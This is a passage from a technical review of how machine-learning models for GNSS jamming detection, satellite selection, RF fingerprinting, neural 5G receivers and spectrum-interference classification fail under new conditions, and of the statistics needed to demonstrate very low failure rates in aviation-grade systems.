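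| Receiver | Trained in | Tested in Area 1 | Tested in Area 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single antenna | Area 1 | 99.6% | 21.9% |
| Single antenna | Area 2 | 15.7% | 98.1% |
| Single antenna | Both areas | 99.6% | 98.1% |
| Four-antenna array | Area 1 | 99.4% | 4.6% |
| Four-antenna array | Area 2 | 4.3% | 99.3% |
| Four-antenna array | Both areas | 99.4% | 99.0% |

Part of this fall occurred because the organisers transmitted three kinds of jamming in Area 2 that they had not used in Area 1. With the weak jammers included, those three kinds made up 1,798 of the array's 2,663 test recordings from Area 2. A model trained in Area 1 has no label for them, so it could not have scored above about 32%. It scored 17%, so it was right on roughly half of the recordings of types it had been trained on. The new signal types and the new surroundings therefore both lowered the score substantially.

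The models that also estimated a jammer's bandwidth and strength did no better. For the single-antenna receiver, the average bandwidth error rose from 0.3 MHz in Area 1 to 15 MHz in Area 2. The error in signal strength rose from 1.2 to 17.7 decibels, and an error of 17.7 decibels is a factor of nearly 60 in power.

Training on both areas brought accuracy back to 98% or more. This shows that one model can learn two areas, but because neither was new to the model by then, its performance in a new area is still unknown.

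Models trained elsewhere and tested on the Jammertest recordings give a better idea of how models perform in new conditions. After training on indoor recordings from the same family of receivers, accuracy ranged from 53.8% to 83.2% depending on the amplifier setting, even though an engineer would regard a change in that setting as small. Training on open-field recordings gave 79.1% accuracy.

Training on simulated data gave the worst results. *The S-ICDF Dataset* (2026) describes a large set of simulated interference on which the best classifier scored 99.89%. A model that Heublein and colleagues (2026) trained on that dataset scored 37.8% on the Norwegian recordings.

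### Choosing satellites by unanimous vote

Kim and Seo (2025), in *Enhancing Urban GNSS Positioning Reliability via Conservative Satellite Selection*, trained three kinds of classifier to tell direct satellite signals from reflected ones. All three used the satellite's elevation, the signal's strength and its agreement with the other signals. Kim and Seo drove through Songdo, a built-up district of Incheon, South Korea, and reserved one road for testing.

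On that road the three classifiers were right 80.9%, 85.9% and 83.2% of the time. Calling every signal direct would have been right 76.9% of the time. Reflected signals made up 23% of the signals on the road, compared with 13% in the training data, so the test included some label shift.

The receiver combines the labels with a three-dimensional map of the buildings. If a signal is labelled direct, the receiver rules out every place where a building would block that satellite. If it is labelled reflected, the receiver keeps only those places. It repeats this for each satellite and reports the region that is left. A single wrong label can rule out the car's true location.

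That makes the method very sensitive to classifier errors. The receiver saw 6.28 satellites on average. If each label is right with probability p and the errors are independent, the probability that all of them are right is about p^6.28. For the least accurate classifier, p was 0.809, which gives 26%. The reported region contained the car in 26.0% of the 146 measurements, which matches this estimate.

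Kim and Seo therefore used a satellite only when all three classifiers agreed on its label. In a stricter version, each classifier also had to be at least 70% confident.

| Satellites used | Region contains the car | Size across the street | Size along the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, labelled by the classifier with the highest containment | 42.5% | 41.6 m | 59.0 m |
| Unanimous labels only | 50.7% | 45.8 m | 79.1 m |
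| Unanimous and confident labels only | 61.0% | 52.3 m | 108.7 m |

With unanimous voting, the receiver reported a region in 145 of the 146 measurements, but the car was inside it in only 74. In the other 71, the user would have had no sign that anything was wrong. The stricter version raised containment to 61.0%, but its region was almost twice as long as the single classifier's, which may explain some of the improvement.

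The vote helped less than it might have because the classifiers tended to make the same errors. They agreed on 86.3% of signals, and even among the agreed labels that also passed the confidence test, 9.2% were wrong. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about 58% of signals, and fewer than 1% of the agreed labels would have been wrong. All three classifiers had learned from the same three measurements on the same roads, so it isn't surprising that their errors overlapped.

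The test was small, with 146 measurements on one road using only GPS satellites. Adding Galileo and other systems would put more satellites in view and should shrink the region, but each extra satellite could also be given a wrong label.

### Recognising a transmitter through another receiver

Researchers have applied radio fingerprinting, which recognises a transmitter by tiny flaws in its hardware, to the broadcasts in which aircraft report their identity and position. There it could in principle help to expose a forgery. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training*, describe the received signal as

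x = g_j( h_ij( f_i( s ) ) )

where s is the intended signal, f_i the flaws of transmitter i, h_ij the effect of the radio path, and g_j the flaws of receiver j. A network trained with one receiver in one place only ever sees the combination, so it can't tell which part belongs to the transmitter.

*Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which accuracy fell from 85% to 9% when the training and test recordings came from different environments. In another, a small variation in the receiver's flaws reduced accuracy by about 20%. Operators can't avoid such changes, because receivers break and need replacing.

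Pan and colleagues trained a network on several receivers, keeping transmitter features separate from receiver features. During training, an extra classifier was trained to recognise the receiver from the transmitter features, and the network adjusted those features until the classifier no longer could. In tests on Wi-Fi recordings, the method was consistently better than the leading alternatives at identifying transmitters through unfamiliar receivers, and it needed no recordings from those receivers in advance.

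### Neural receivers

Simulators let researchers change one setting at a time, so simulated tests of neural receivers isolate causes better than field recordings do. In *When Does a Neural Receiver Help?*, Elnashar (2026) compared a publicly available neural receiver for 5G base stations with a conventional one in 16 simulated conditions. The conventional receiver uses symbols known in advance, called *pilots*, to measure how the radio path distorted the signal, then corrects the data accordingly. Elnashar measured how strong the signal had to be, relative to noise, for 90% of data blocks to arrive intact.

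The neural receiver needed 0.9 to 2.0 decibels less signal power than the comparison receiver in three conditions, and the two tied in ten others. With the simplest modulation, which was rare in its training data, the neural receiver needed about two decibels more. A two-decibel difference is equivalent to about 58% more transmitter power.

The neural receiver failed when a phone used an ordinary setting that was missing from the training data. A phone in this test could send one, two or three pilot symbols in each time slot, but the training data included only one or two. A third pilot gives a receiver more information, and the conventional receiver handled it without trouble. The neural receiver got every block wrong at all signal levels from 4 decibels upward. Its outputs looked normal, but at high signal levels about 7% of the bits were wrong with high confidence.

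The conventional receiver failed completely when the simulated phone moved fast enough to shift the signal by 500 hertz, which is about 154 km/h at the frequency used. The neural receiver kept working because its training data covered shifts of that size.

Tasin and Al-Imran (2026) found that pilots can also make a neural receiver look better than it is (*Fixed pilot sequences can overstate the gains of learned MIMO-OFDM receivers*). A phone's power amplifier slightly distorts the pilots along with the data, which causes an error in the channel estimate. The error depends on the exact sequence of pilot symbols. If a simulation always sends the same sequence, the error never changes, and a network can memorise it instead of learning to undo the amplifier's distortion. Sionna, an open-source simulator for this kind of research, uses a fixed sequence by default. In 5G the pilots vary, so the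 memorised correction would be useless.

Tasin and Al-Imran built a network that could easily memorise the error, as a check on their method. It cut bit errors by 14–22% on its training sequence but increased them by 2–18% on every other sequence they tried. They also tested a more standard neural receiver. After a short training run, its gain was 37 percentage points larger on the training sequence than on unfamiliar ones. Training for nine times as long narrowed the difference to 9 points. Much of this 9-point difference also appeared with a simulated amplifier that caused no distortion, so amplifier distortion was only part of the cause.

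A much simpler method, averaging the channel estimate over neighbouring frequencies, did well on all 107 sequences tested. It cut bit errors by about 30% and needed no training. It works because, when echoes arrive close together, the radio path changes only gradually from one frequency to the next, whereas the amplifier's error varies erratically. The method stops working well when the echoes are more spread out, but an engineer can predict this from the same physics.

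Several newer neural receivers have kept their performance in simulated conditions they weren't trained for:

- *CARNet* (2026) describes a receiver that chooses among specialised sub-networks according to the radio path. In an urban setting absent from its training, its lead over other neural receivers grew.
- *FM-Receiver* (2026) reports good results for a large pretrained model in frequency bands it had never seen, without retraining.
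- *Low-Overhead Receiver Design for Data-Dependent Superimposed Training via Deep Learning* (2026) tested a receiver trained for a phone moving at 108 km/h under other speeds and echo delays. Its channel estimates got worse, but it recovered the data almost as well.

These results are encouraging, but the designers chose the unfamiliar conditions in each case, and that choice can matter a great deal. In *Hybrid Neural/Traditional OFDM Receiver with Learnable Decider* (2025), the neural receiver worked on one new type of radio path that resembled the training data but failed on another that didn't. Engineers can often calculate how a conventional receiver will perform on a specified type of path. According to *Has The Physical Layer Matured?* (2026), this is much harder for a neural receiver once conditions have shifted.

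### Deliberate interference

Weather, buildings and replacement parts change conditions without any aim. An attacker can search for the change that does the most harm, so the relevant error is the worst one within the attacker's reach:

E[ max ℓ( f(x + δ), y ) ], with the power of δ at most ε

Here δ is the signal that the attacker adds and ε limits its power. An ordinary test does not maximize the error over δ, so a model can do very well on it and still have a worst-case error close to 100%.

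Researchers have known since the late 2010s that a crafted signal can change the label a neural network assigns to a much stronger radio signal, even though random noise of the same power as the crafted signal would have almost no effect. The most dramatic results depend on the attacker knowing both the model and the radio path in detail. Real attackers usually know less, so they are less likely to succeed, but success is still possible. Training a model on crafted signals makes it more resistant to similar attacks, but often less accurate on ordinary signals, and gives no assurance against different attacks.

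A new kind of attack may fool a classifier without being carefully crafted. A classifier with a fixed list of labels has to assign one of them to an unfamiliar signal. When Heublein and colleagues (2026) moved the array's classifier from Area 1 to Area 2, it labelled 306 of 325 recordings of one unfamiliar kind of jamming as spoofing. Missing real spoofing is usually more dangerous than mistaking jamming for spoofing. A detector could miss a new type of spoofing because it may not leave the traces the detector learned from its training data. Models can also misclassify familiar types. After training in both areas, the model that also estimated bandwidth and strength mistook 74 of the array's 233 spoofing recordings from Area 2 for jamming.

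### What the experiments have in common

The complete or near-complete failures mostly involved something missing from the training data, such as a type of jamming or a particular number of pilot signals. Changes of degree, such as a different speed or echo delay, usually reduced a neural receiver's performance much less. In field recordings, the most common cause is the receiver's hardware, and changing the amplifier setting or replacing the receiver was enough to make a model much less accurate. Reflections and other features of the site are almost as common a cause. None of the field studies varied hardware, site and signal type one at a time, so nobody can yet say how much each contributes.

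More varied training data helped the jamming classifiers, but the largest gains came from adding recordings of the test sites. Physics can also help. Mohanty and Gao point out that decades of refinement have made physics-based positioning methods predictable in different environments. Predictable methods can still fail badly, as the conventional 5G receiver did at high speed.

Laboratory and simulator scores predict field performance poorly. Jamming classifiers scored 62 percentage points lower in the field than in simulation. Neither Elnashar nor Tasin and Al-Imran measured this gap for neural receivers, because they trained and tested entirely in simulation.

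Even in the field recordings, the interference was staged. The researchers carried their own jammers past the highway stations, and the Norwegian authorities scheduled every transmission at Jammertest. This is partly because causing such interference is normally illegal without special permission. Kim and Seo used ordinary GPS signals recorded on an ordinary road, but by a single test car. None of these experiments followed a learned model through months of routine service, with unstaged jamming, ageing equipment and repairs.

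## How much does a test result prove about rare, dangerous errors?

In August 2026 the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences (NTIA-ITS), a laboratory of the US agency that manages the federal government's use of spectrum, presented a radio model with a full count of its errors. The count makes it possible to work out what the model's test score proves. The model predicts whether a group of transmitters will interfere with a particular receiver. A spectrum-sharing controller must determine this before it lets them transmit.

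### An interference classifier with 81% accuracy

Ballard and Eales (2026), in *Training Aggregate Receiver-Transmitter Interference Classifiers*, built about 100,000 synthetic scenes set across the continental United States. Each scene has one receiver and tens to thousands of transmitters, in a city or the countryside. Real-world data would have been better, but it doesn't exist at that scale.

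The test's reference answers come from the Irregular Terrain Model (ITM), an older program that estimates how much terrain and distance weaken a signal. ITM takes about 240 microseconds per transmitter, so a scene with 5,000 transmitters takes 1.2 seconds. The classifier needs about 50 milliseconds.

The classifier gives one of four answers. On 5,000 validation scenes, its answers compared with ITM's as follows:

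| ITM's answer | Classifier: no interference | Classifier: probably none | Classifier: probable interference | Classifier: interference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 810 | 139 | 29 | 19 | 997 |
| Probably none | 39 | 791 | 54 | 45 | 929 |
| Probable interference | 31 | 199 | 258 | 27 | 515 |
| Interference | 77 | 247 | 63 | 2,172 | 2,559 |
| Total | 957 | 1,376 | 404 | 2,263 | 5,000 |

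The two programs gave the same answer in 4,031 scenes, or about 81%. Agreement rises to 86% if "probable interference" and "interference" count as the same answer, and the two clear answers do too. Ballard and Eales report a rate of about 2% for catastrophic errors, such as calling an interfering scene clear, and say this is too high for real-world use.

The 2% figure understates the danger because it is a share of all scenes, including those with no interference to miss. The classifier called 77 of the 2,559 interfering scenes clear, which is 3.0%. The error rate is higher still for an operator who lets transmitters switch on whenever the classifier answers "no interference". The classifier gave that answer 957 times, and it was wrong in the same 77 scenes, which is 8.0%, or about one in twelve.

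Most of the serious disagreements were also in the dangerous direction. For 554 scenes, the classifier's result was on the clear side and ITM's was on the interference side, while the reverse was true for only 147. The reported 2% seems to include errors in both directions, since the 77 missed cases make up 1.5% of the scenes and the 19 opposite errors, which would only have wasted spectrum, bring the total to 1.9%.

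When Ballard and Eales counted only high-confidence scenes, the catastrophic error rate fell to about 0.3%. They don't report how many scenes qualified. If 1,000 did, 0.3% is three errors, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.9%.

All these figures show agreement with ITM, not with measured interference. The scenes also assume antennas that radiate equally in all directions, and they contain no transmitters in neighbouring bands. The test therefore provides no evidence about cases like an FM station close in frequency to an instrument landing system.

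Within those limits, 5,000 scenes were enough to reject the classifier for unsupervised use, though showing that a model is good enough is much harder. Seventy-seven errors in 2,559 scenes put the true miss rate between roughly 2.4% and 3.7%.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a better version made no catastrophic errors at all in 5,000 scenes. If each scene independently has probability p of causing one, the chance of seeing none in n scenes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

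(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 5,000 scenes it gives an upper bound of 0.06%, or one catastrophic error in about 1,700 scenes. Only 2,559 of the scenes contained interference, so the bound on the miss rate would be about twice as high, at 0.12%.

The bound means that a system any worse would have had less than a 5% chance of passing, not that the system has a 95% chance of being this good.

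| Largest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free trials needed | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 uses | 30,000 uses | 30 days at 1,000 uses a day |
| 2 in 10 million approaches, ICAO's integrity risk for Category I | 15 million approaches | 41 years at 1,000 approaches a day |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours | about 340,000 years for one unit |

A system that exactly met the integrity requirement would have only a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 15 million approaches without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system would need a failure rate about 28 times lower than required. If the test allows one failure, the number of approaches rises to about 24 million.

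The same arithmetic appears in IEC 61508, a general international standard for safety-related electronic systems. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the standard's advisory table. In that table, continuously operating software needs three billion failure-free hours to support the strictest level at 95% confidence.

### Why testing alone can't reach one in a billion

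In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why aviation uses such a strict limit for catastrophic failures as one per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure from a single system over its 30-year life, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

They then work out what failure-free running can show. Suppose failures occur at an unknown constant rate, and the assessor starts with no opinion about what it is. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

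R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of another thousand without failure is therefore 50%, and reaching the same chance for a billion hours would take a billion hours of failure-free testing. An assessor who can test for only a thousand hours but wants a 50% chance of a million hours without failure essentially has to believe the system is that reliable before testing starts.

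Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach the same conclusion from conventional statistics. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the expected wait for the first failure is about 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten it to 114 years.

Fixing bugs as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the remaining bugs tend to be rarer and take longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement in a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Littlewood and Strigini saw a similar pattern in a command-and-control system,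 where nearly twelve times as much testing raised the estimated time between failures less than fourfold.

The benefit of redundancy depends on whether the redundant programs fail independently. Suppose three separately written programs vote, and each fails once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, the combined system fails about three times in a trillion runs, or roughly once per 100 million hours at one run per second. If they aren't, the failure probability could be as high as 1% per hour. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independent failures would produce. Kim and Seo's satellite classifiers had the same weakness, since they often agreed on the wrong label.

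A developer's good record adds only a little evidence. If we have no prior opinion about a development method, n successes in n projects give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next project will succeed. After ten successes, the next project still has a one-in-twelve chance of failure.

Butler and Finelli identify an exception. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers can cover the expected wait for a one-in-a-billion failure in about 16 months. They warn that systems with such infrequent inputs usually take longer to run, and that someone or something still has to check each answer.

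Ashmore (2014) is more hopeful, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. This is consistent with the earlier papers, which object to extreme targets rather than to measurement. Thirty thousand trials are feasible for many systems.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the larger system so that it doesn't need extremely reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidance under which no safety case may rely on software failing less often than once in 10,000 demands. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reports that the target for the software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station was one failure in 1,000 demands.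 A hard-wired second system had a target of one in 10,000.

### Adding evidence from before the test

Assessors usually know something about a system before testing it, perhaps from design analyses, earlier tests or experience with similar products. Bayesian statistics can combine that evidence with a test result. But it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend such a distribution in detail.

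*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires much less from the assessor, who states only what the evidence supports, such as "75% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000". The method then uses the prior distribution that gives the least favourable result among all those consistent with that statement.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, apply the method to that example, where the requirement is at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Let θ be the prior confidence (0.75), ε the failure probability it refers to (10⁻⁵) and b the required bound (10⁻⁴). In the worst prior, the good system is only just as good as stated, with a failure probability of exactly ε. The bad system is only just unacceptable, at b, which makes it as hard as possible to expose by testing. After n independent demands without failure, the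 confidence that the system meets the requirement is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ ]

After 20,500 demands, the good system would have had an 81% chance of a clean record and the bad one a 13% chance. The formula gives 0.611 / (0.611 + 0.032), or 95%. The rule of three needs 30,000 demands for its own kind of 95%, so the earlier evidence saves about a third of the testing. The saving depends heavily on the prior confidence:

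| Prior confidence in 1 failure per 100,000 | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence in 1 per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 75% | 20,500 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

Even with this method, an assessor with 75% prior confidence that a system is ten times better than the integrity requirement would still need about 10 million failure-free approaches to show that it meets the requirement. That 75% would also be hard to justify for a learned model, because small changes in hardware or site have caused such large failures.

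A prior that looks neutral can be optimistic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers an assessor who wants 99% confidence that a program will handle its next 46 demands. If every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the total probability that this prior gives to each of three broad ranges of failure probability, and assumed the worst case within them. The number of demands needed rose to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on the ranges chosen. One failure during the test raised it above 52,000. With some other ranges, no number of later successes could make up for a single failure.

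Daniels and Tudor object to the whole statistical approach. They argue that a program doesn't wear out and that it fails every time the same circumstances recur, so it has no failure rate in the sense that a bearing does. They imagine software that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run perfectly for 35,040 hours by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. The rule of three would have put its failure rate below one in 11,700 hours.

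Butler and Finelli agree that software doesn't wear out, but they say the randomness comes from the inputs, which arrive unpredictably. That answers the objection in principle, but the leap-year program shows how easily a long record can miss a condition that matters. The objection is strongest against simple counts of operating hours. It is weaker against tests that sample conditions at random from a well-described operational design domain, although a designer who forgot leap years might also leave them out of that description.

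Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that, for extremely low failure rates, the assessor's initial beliefs strongly influence the result, so someone has to justify those beliefs by other means.

### What breaks the arithmetic

The rule of three assumes independent trials. Radio recordings and video frames rarely are independent, because neighbouring samples share the same weather, site and equipment. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a network that finds runways in camera images, developed for an autonomous cargo aircraft. The final test set contains 3,488 images from nine flights. If the network got all of them right and the images were independent, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be 0.09%. But if failures depend on conditions that last a whole flight, such as haze or a dirty lens, the test has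 only nine independent trials, and the bound rises to 28% of flights. The strength of the evidence lies somewhere between these two cases, and the number of images isn't enough to determine where.

Even a slight suspicion that test outcomes are correlated can limit how confident an assessor can become, no matter how many tests the system passes. In both of their papers, Salako and Zhao let the assessor assign some probability to the possibility that outcomes tend to repeat. In the extreme case, a system that passes its first test passes all the rest, however unreliable it may be in service. This could happen if the tests are all too easy or if the program that checks the answers overlooks failures.

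In the worked case above, the assessor began with a 25% doubt about the system. Suppose 5 of those 25 percentage points are the probability that the system is bad and its test results are perfectly correlated. Confidence then rises from 75% to a peak of about 90% after 36,000 failure-free tests, and never reaches 95%. Further failure-free tests lower it, to 85% after 100,000 and 43% after 300,000. A good system that fails once in 100,000 demands would have only a 5% chance of passing 300,000 in a row, so a flawed test becomes the more likely explanation.

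Confidence doesn't collapse in this way if the software might be free of faults, because a fault-free program would pass every test. Salako and Zhao think a simple reactor protection system could be fault-free, but not a self-driving car's software, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. The same reasoning applies to a learned navigation system.

A bound on the failure rate can also become invalid when the mix of conditions changes. Suppose a receiver completes 30,000 test approaches without failure, 30 of them during severe ionospheric disturbance. The upper bound on its overall failure rate is one in 10,000, but the 30 disturbed approaches only show that the failure rate in those conditions is below about 10%. If solar activity makes such disturbance ten times as common, the receiver could fail once in 1,000 approaches without contradicting the test results.

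The mix also affects the interference classifier, here favourably. Just over half of its validation scenes contained interference. If only 10% did, and its error rate on each kind of scene stayed the same, about 0.9% of its "no interference" answers would be wrong instead of 8.0%, while the miss rate would stay at 3.0%. A buyer who sees only one of these percentages can't tell how it will change in service.

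Testing for rare failures also requires very accurate reference answers. A system that just meets the integrity requirement would fail about three times in 15 million approaches. If the reference position is badly wrong once in 100,000 approaches, it will produce about 150 false failures over the same test, and engineers will have to investigate them all to find the three real ones. Missed failures are worse because nobody investigates them. If the check misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If the model and the reference make the same mistake, the check misses it every time. A classifier scored against ITM is marked correct when it reproduces ITM's errors, so even a perfect score would put no bound on how often those errors occur.

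Finally, the count of approaches applies to only one version of the system. Daniels and Tudor say that a new software version has to start again from zero unless its developers can show why the earlier results still apply. That is difficult for a retrained model, because D'Amour and colleagues found differences between models with equal test scores. If a supplier retrains every 90 days and the fleet makes 1,000 approaches a day, each version completes at most 90,000 approaches. Even with no failures, that would only support an upper bound of one failure in 30,000 approaches, about 170 times the allowed integrity risk.

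### Simulation and the search for failures

A simulator makes large numbers of trials practical. At the speeds that Ballard and Eales report, one processor could run both ITM and the classifier on 15 million scenes of 5,000 transmitters in about seven months, and 100 processors could do it in a little over two days. These trials would measure very precisely how often the classifier disagrees with ITM.

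Flight simulation is slower, so Durand and colleagues use a method that chooses which cases to test. Their safety analysis allows the runway detector to miss the runway once in 10,000 approaches. This is much looser than the integrity requirement, because other systems check the detector's output before it can affect the aircraft. They describe each simulated approach by its distance from the runway and its angle of descent, and state how likely each combination is. After each round of tests, the program fits a quick-to-compute statistical approximation of where the detector fails and uses it to pick the next cases. These cluster around the boundary between success and failure, where tests are most informative.

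They stopped after 33 rounds to illustrate the method. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 in 1,000, or 58 times the limit. Many of the failures were far from the runway, so one option was to switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of it, where the detector would meet the requirement. A single average over the whole approach would not have revealed that option.

Their method relies partly on *importance sampling*, which tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. If P(x) is the probability of condition x in service and Q(x) its probability in the test, each failure counts with weight P(x)/Q(x):

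failure probability ≈ (1/n) Σ fail(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Here fail(xᵢ) is 1 if the system fails in test i and 0 otherwise. Suppose low sun over a wet runway occurs in one approach in 100,000, and a detector misses the runway in 10% of such cases and never otherwise, so its true failure probability is one in a million. Ordinary random simulation would need about 100 million runs to estimate that to within roughly 10%. If half of the simulated approaches have low sun and a wet runway, 2,000 runs give about the same precision. About 100 will fail, each with a weight of 0.00001/0.5, and the formula again gives about one in a million.

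The estimate depends on the assumed frequency of those conditions. If they occur in one approach in 10,000, the estimate is ten times too low. It also assumes that the engineers know where the detector fails. The other 1,000 runs covered every other kind of approach, and finding no failures there only shows that the failure rate is below 0.3%. That limit is 3,000 times the estimate, so a second weakness that nobody thought to sample could make failures much more common than estimated.

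Testers can search for such weaknesses. One method, adaptive stress testing, which Durand and colleagues review, uses reinforcement learning to steer a simulation towards likely sequences of events that end in failure. It suits systems that make a series of decisions, and in 2023 nobody had extended it to models that process single images. A failure found this way can be a convincing reason to reject or redesign a system. A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret because its trials aren't a random sample of operation, so the rule of three doesn't apply.

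All these methods also depend on the simulator, and Heublein and colleagues' jamming results show how far simulated and real signals can differ. Durand and colleagues recommend flying some of the cases their method selects, to check whether the real detector fails where the simulated one does. These flights are a good use of scarce flight time, but they mainly test the simulator near failures it already reproduces. If the simulator omits a hazard, such as a new kind of jammer or glare from a newly built glass roof, engineers can discover it only in real operation. There, n approaches without a failure still support an upper bound on the failure rate no lower than 3/n.

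## What can be shown about a model and its data before it is used?

To support the integrity requirement for a Category I approach by testing alone, a developer would need 15 million approaches without a failure. A developer can also gather evidence that doesn't depend on counting trials, by examining the training data, deriving a mathematical limit on the model's error, or proving that the model gives acceptable answers for every input in a given range. Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a two-year EU-funded project, tried all three on aviation systems and published its results in May 2024.

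EASA managed the project to support its own guidance on machine learning. EASA (2024) lists three organisations in the consortium that did the work: Airbus Protect, a safety consultancy owned by Airbus; LNE, France's national testing laboratory; and Numalis, which sells software for verifying neural networks.

The consortium studied three systems. One transcribes air traffic controllers' speech, and its developers want at most 10% of the words to be wrong. Another finds dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy. The third and smallest, ACAS Xu, tells a drone which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. It relies on very large lookup tables, and researchers have trained small neural networks to reproduce them in less memory.

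### Do the data cover the conditions?

Data are *complete* if they include every kind of situation in the operational design domain, and *representative* if each situation is as common in the data as it is in service. These aims conflict. If blowing snow affects one approach in 1,000, a representative set of 10,000 approaches includes about ten with snow, which is too few to learn from. Adding 1,000 more approaches with snow makes the data more complete but less representative.

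Completeness is also hard to measure. Suppose the domain of a camera-based landing aid lists eight conditions, such as sun angle and haze, with five levels each. There are 5⁸, or 390,625, full combinations but only 700 pairs of levels from two different conditions, so a developer can cover every pair while omitting nearly all the full combinations. Neither count includes conditions that nobody listed. The Jammertest recordings from Area 1 had a similar gap, because they lacked three kinds of jamming used in Area 2.

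The executive summary of the *MLEAP* project, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, identifies more than fifteen factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. The consortium tried academic methods and commercial tools on tables, images and speech. None could isolate even a few of these factors, and the speech experiments produced nothing helpful, but the methods did help experts structure their own analysis. An objective measure of either property would require knowing the full range of situations and how often each occurs. This is rarely possible except in systems like ACAS Xu, whose inputs are a few bounded quantities.

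A trained model can also reveal faults in its data. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the project's full report, describes a side experiment on heartbeat recordings. The model's classification of some recordings changed when the consortium allowed for slight noise, and several of these recordings were mislabelled. In another check, removing a single recording and retraining the model changed its test accuracy by up to about 10%, though chance differences between training runs may explain some of that. This check was impractical for the large speech network because one training run on the project's server would have taken an estimated 2,000 days.

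### How much does a generalisation bound promise?

A *generalisation bound* limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data, provided both come from the same distribution. One of the simplest bounds applies when training selects a model f from a finite set H. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

Here R(f) is the true error rate, R̂(f) is the error rate on the n training examples, and |H| is the number of models that training could have produced. The more models there are to choose from, the more likely one of them fits the examples by luck.

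If a network has d parameters and each takes up 32 bits, there are 2³²ᵈ possible networks, and ln|H| is about 22d. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. With 100 million training examples and δ = 0.05, the square root comes to 0.038, so the true error rate is at most 3.8 percentage points above the training error.

The damage detector has at least 7 million parameters, and the consortium fine-tuned it on 3,695 images, so the square root is about 145. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound doesn't rule out a detector that is always wrong. Researchers call such a bound *vacuous*. With a billion images, the square root would still be 0.28.

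The consortium used more refined bounds, but they gave a similar picture. The table shows the range of four bounds for each system.

| System | Parameters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 0.02 to 1.2 | 0.008 to 0.1 |
| Damage detector | 7 million | 2,250 to 1.6 million | 15 to 4,642 |
| Speech transcription | 310 million | 810 to 3 billion | 7 to 16,425 |

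Even the ACAS Xu bounds don't limit how often the network gives the wrong advice. The network predicts a score for each of five options and chooses the lowest, and the scores can be very close. If two scores differ by 1%, errors of just over 0.5% in opposite directions can reverse their order.

Useful bounds for deep networks exist. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Than and Phan describe earlier bounds that mostly covered small, randomised or compressed models, including compressed language models. Compression helps because fewer bits mean fewer possible models. If engineers could compress the damage detector to 10,000 bits, the bound on the gap would still be 97 percentage points with 3,695 images, but only about 6 points with a million. That guarantee would apply only to the compressed model, not the original. Than and Phan's own bounds need no changes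 to the trained network. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) continues the search for tight bounds, using the quality of a network's internal representations. MLEAP's negative result therefore still holds for the two large networks it tested, but not for deep networks in general.

A held-out test would still be needed even with better bounds. After training, engineers have only one model to judge, so |H| = 1, and a test on 3,695 new images would limit the gap to 2 percentage points. A bound is more useful before training, when it can help engineers choose a network small enough for the data they have.

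Both methods apply only to the training distribution. Guaranteeing performance on unseen data therefore requires checking that inputs fit this distribution, according to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean.

### Proving that every input gives an acceptable answer

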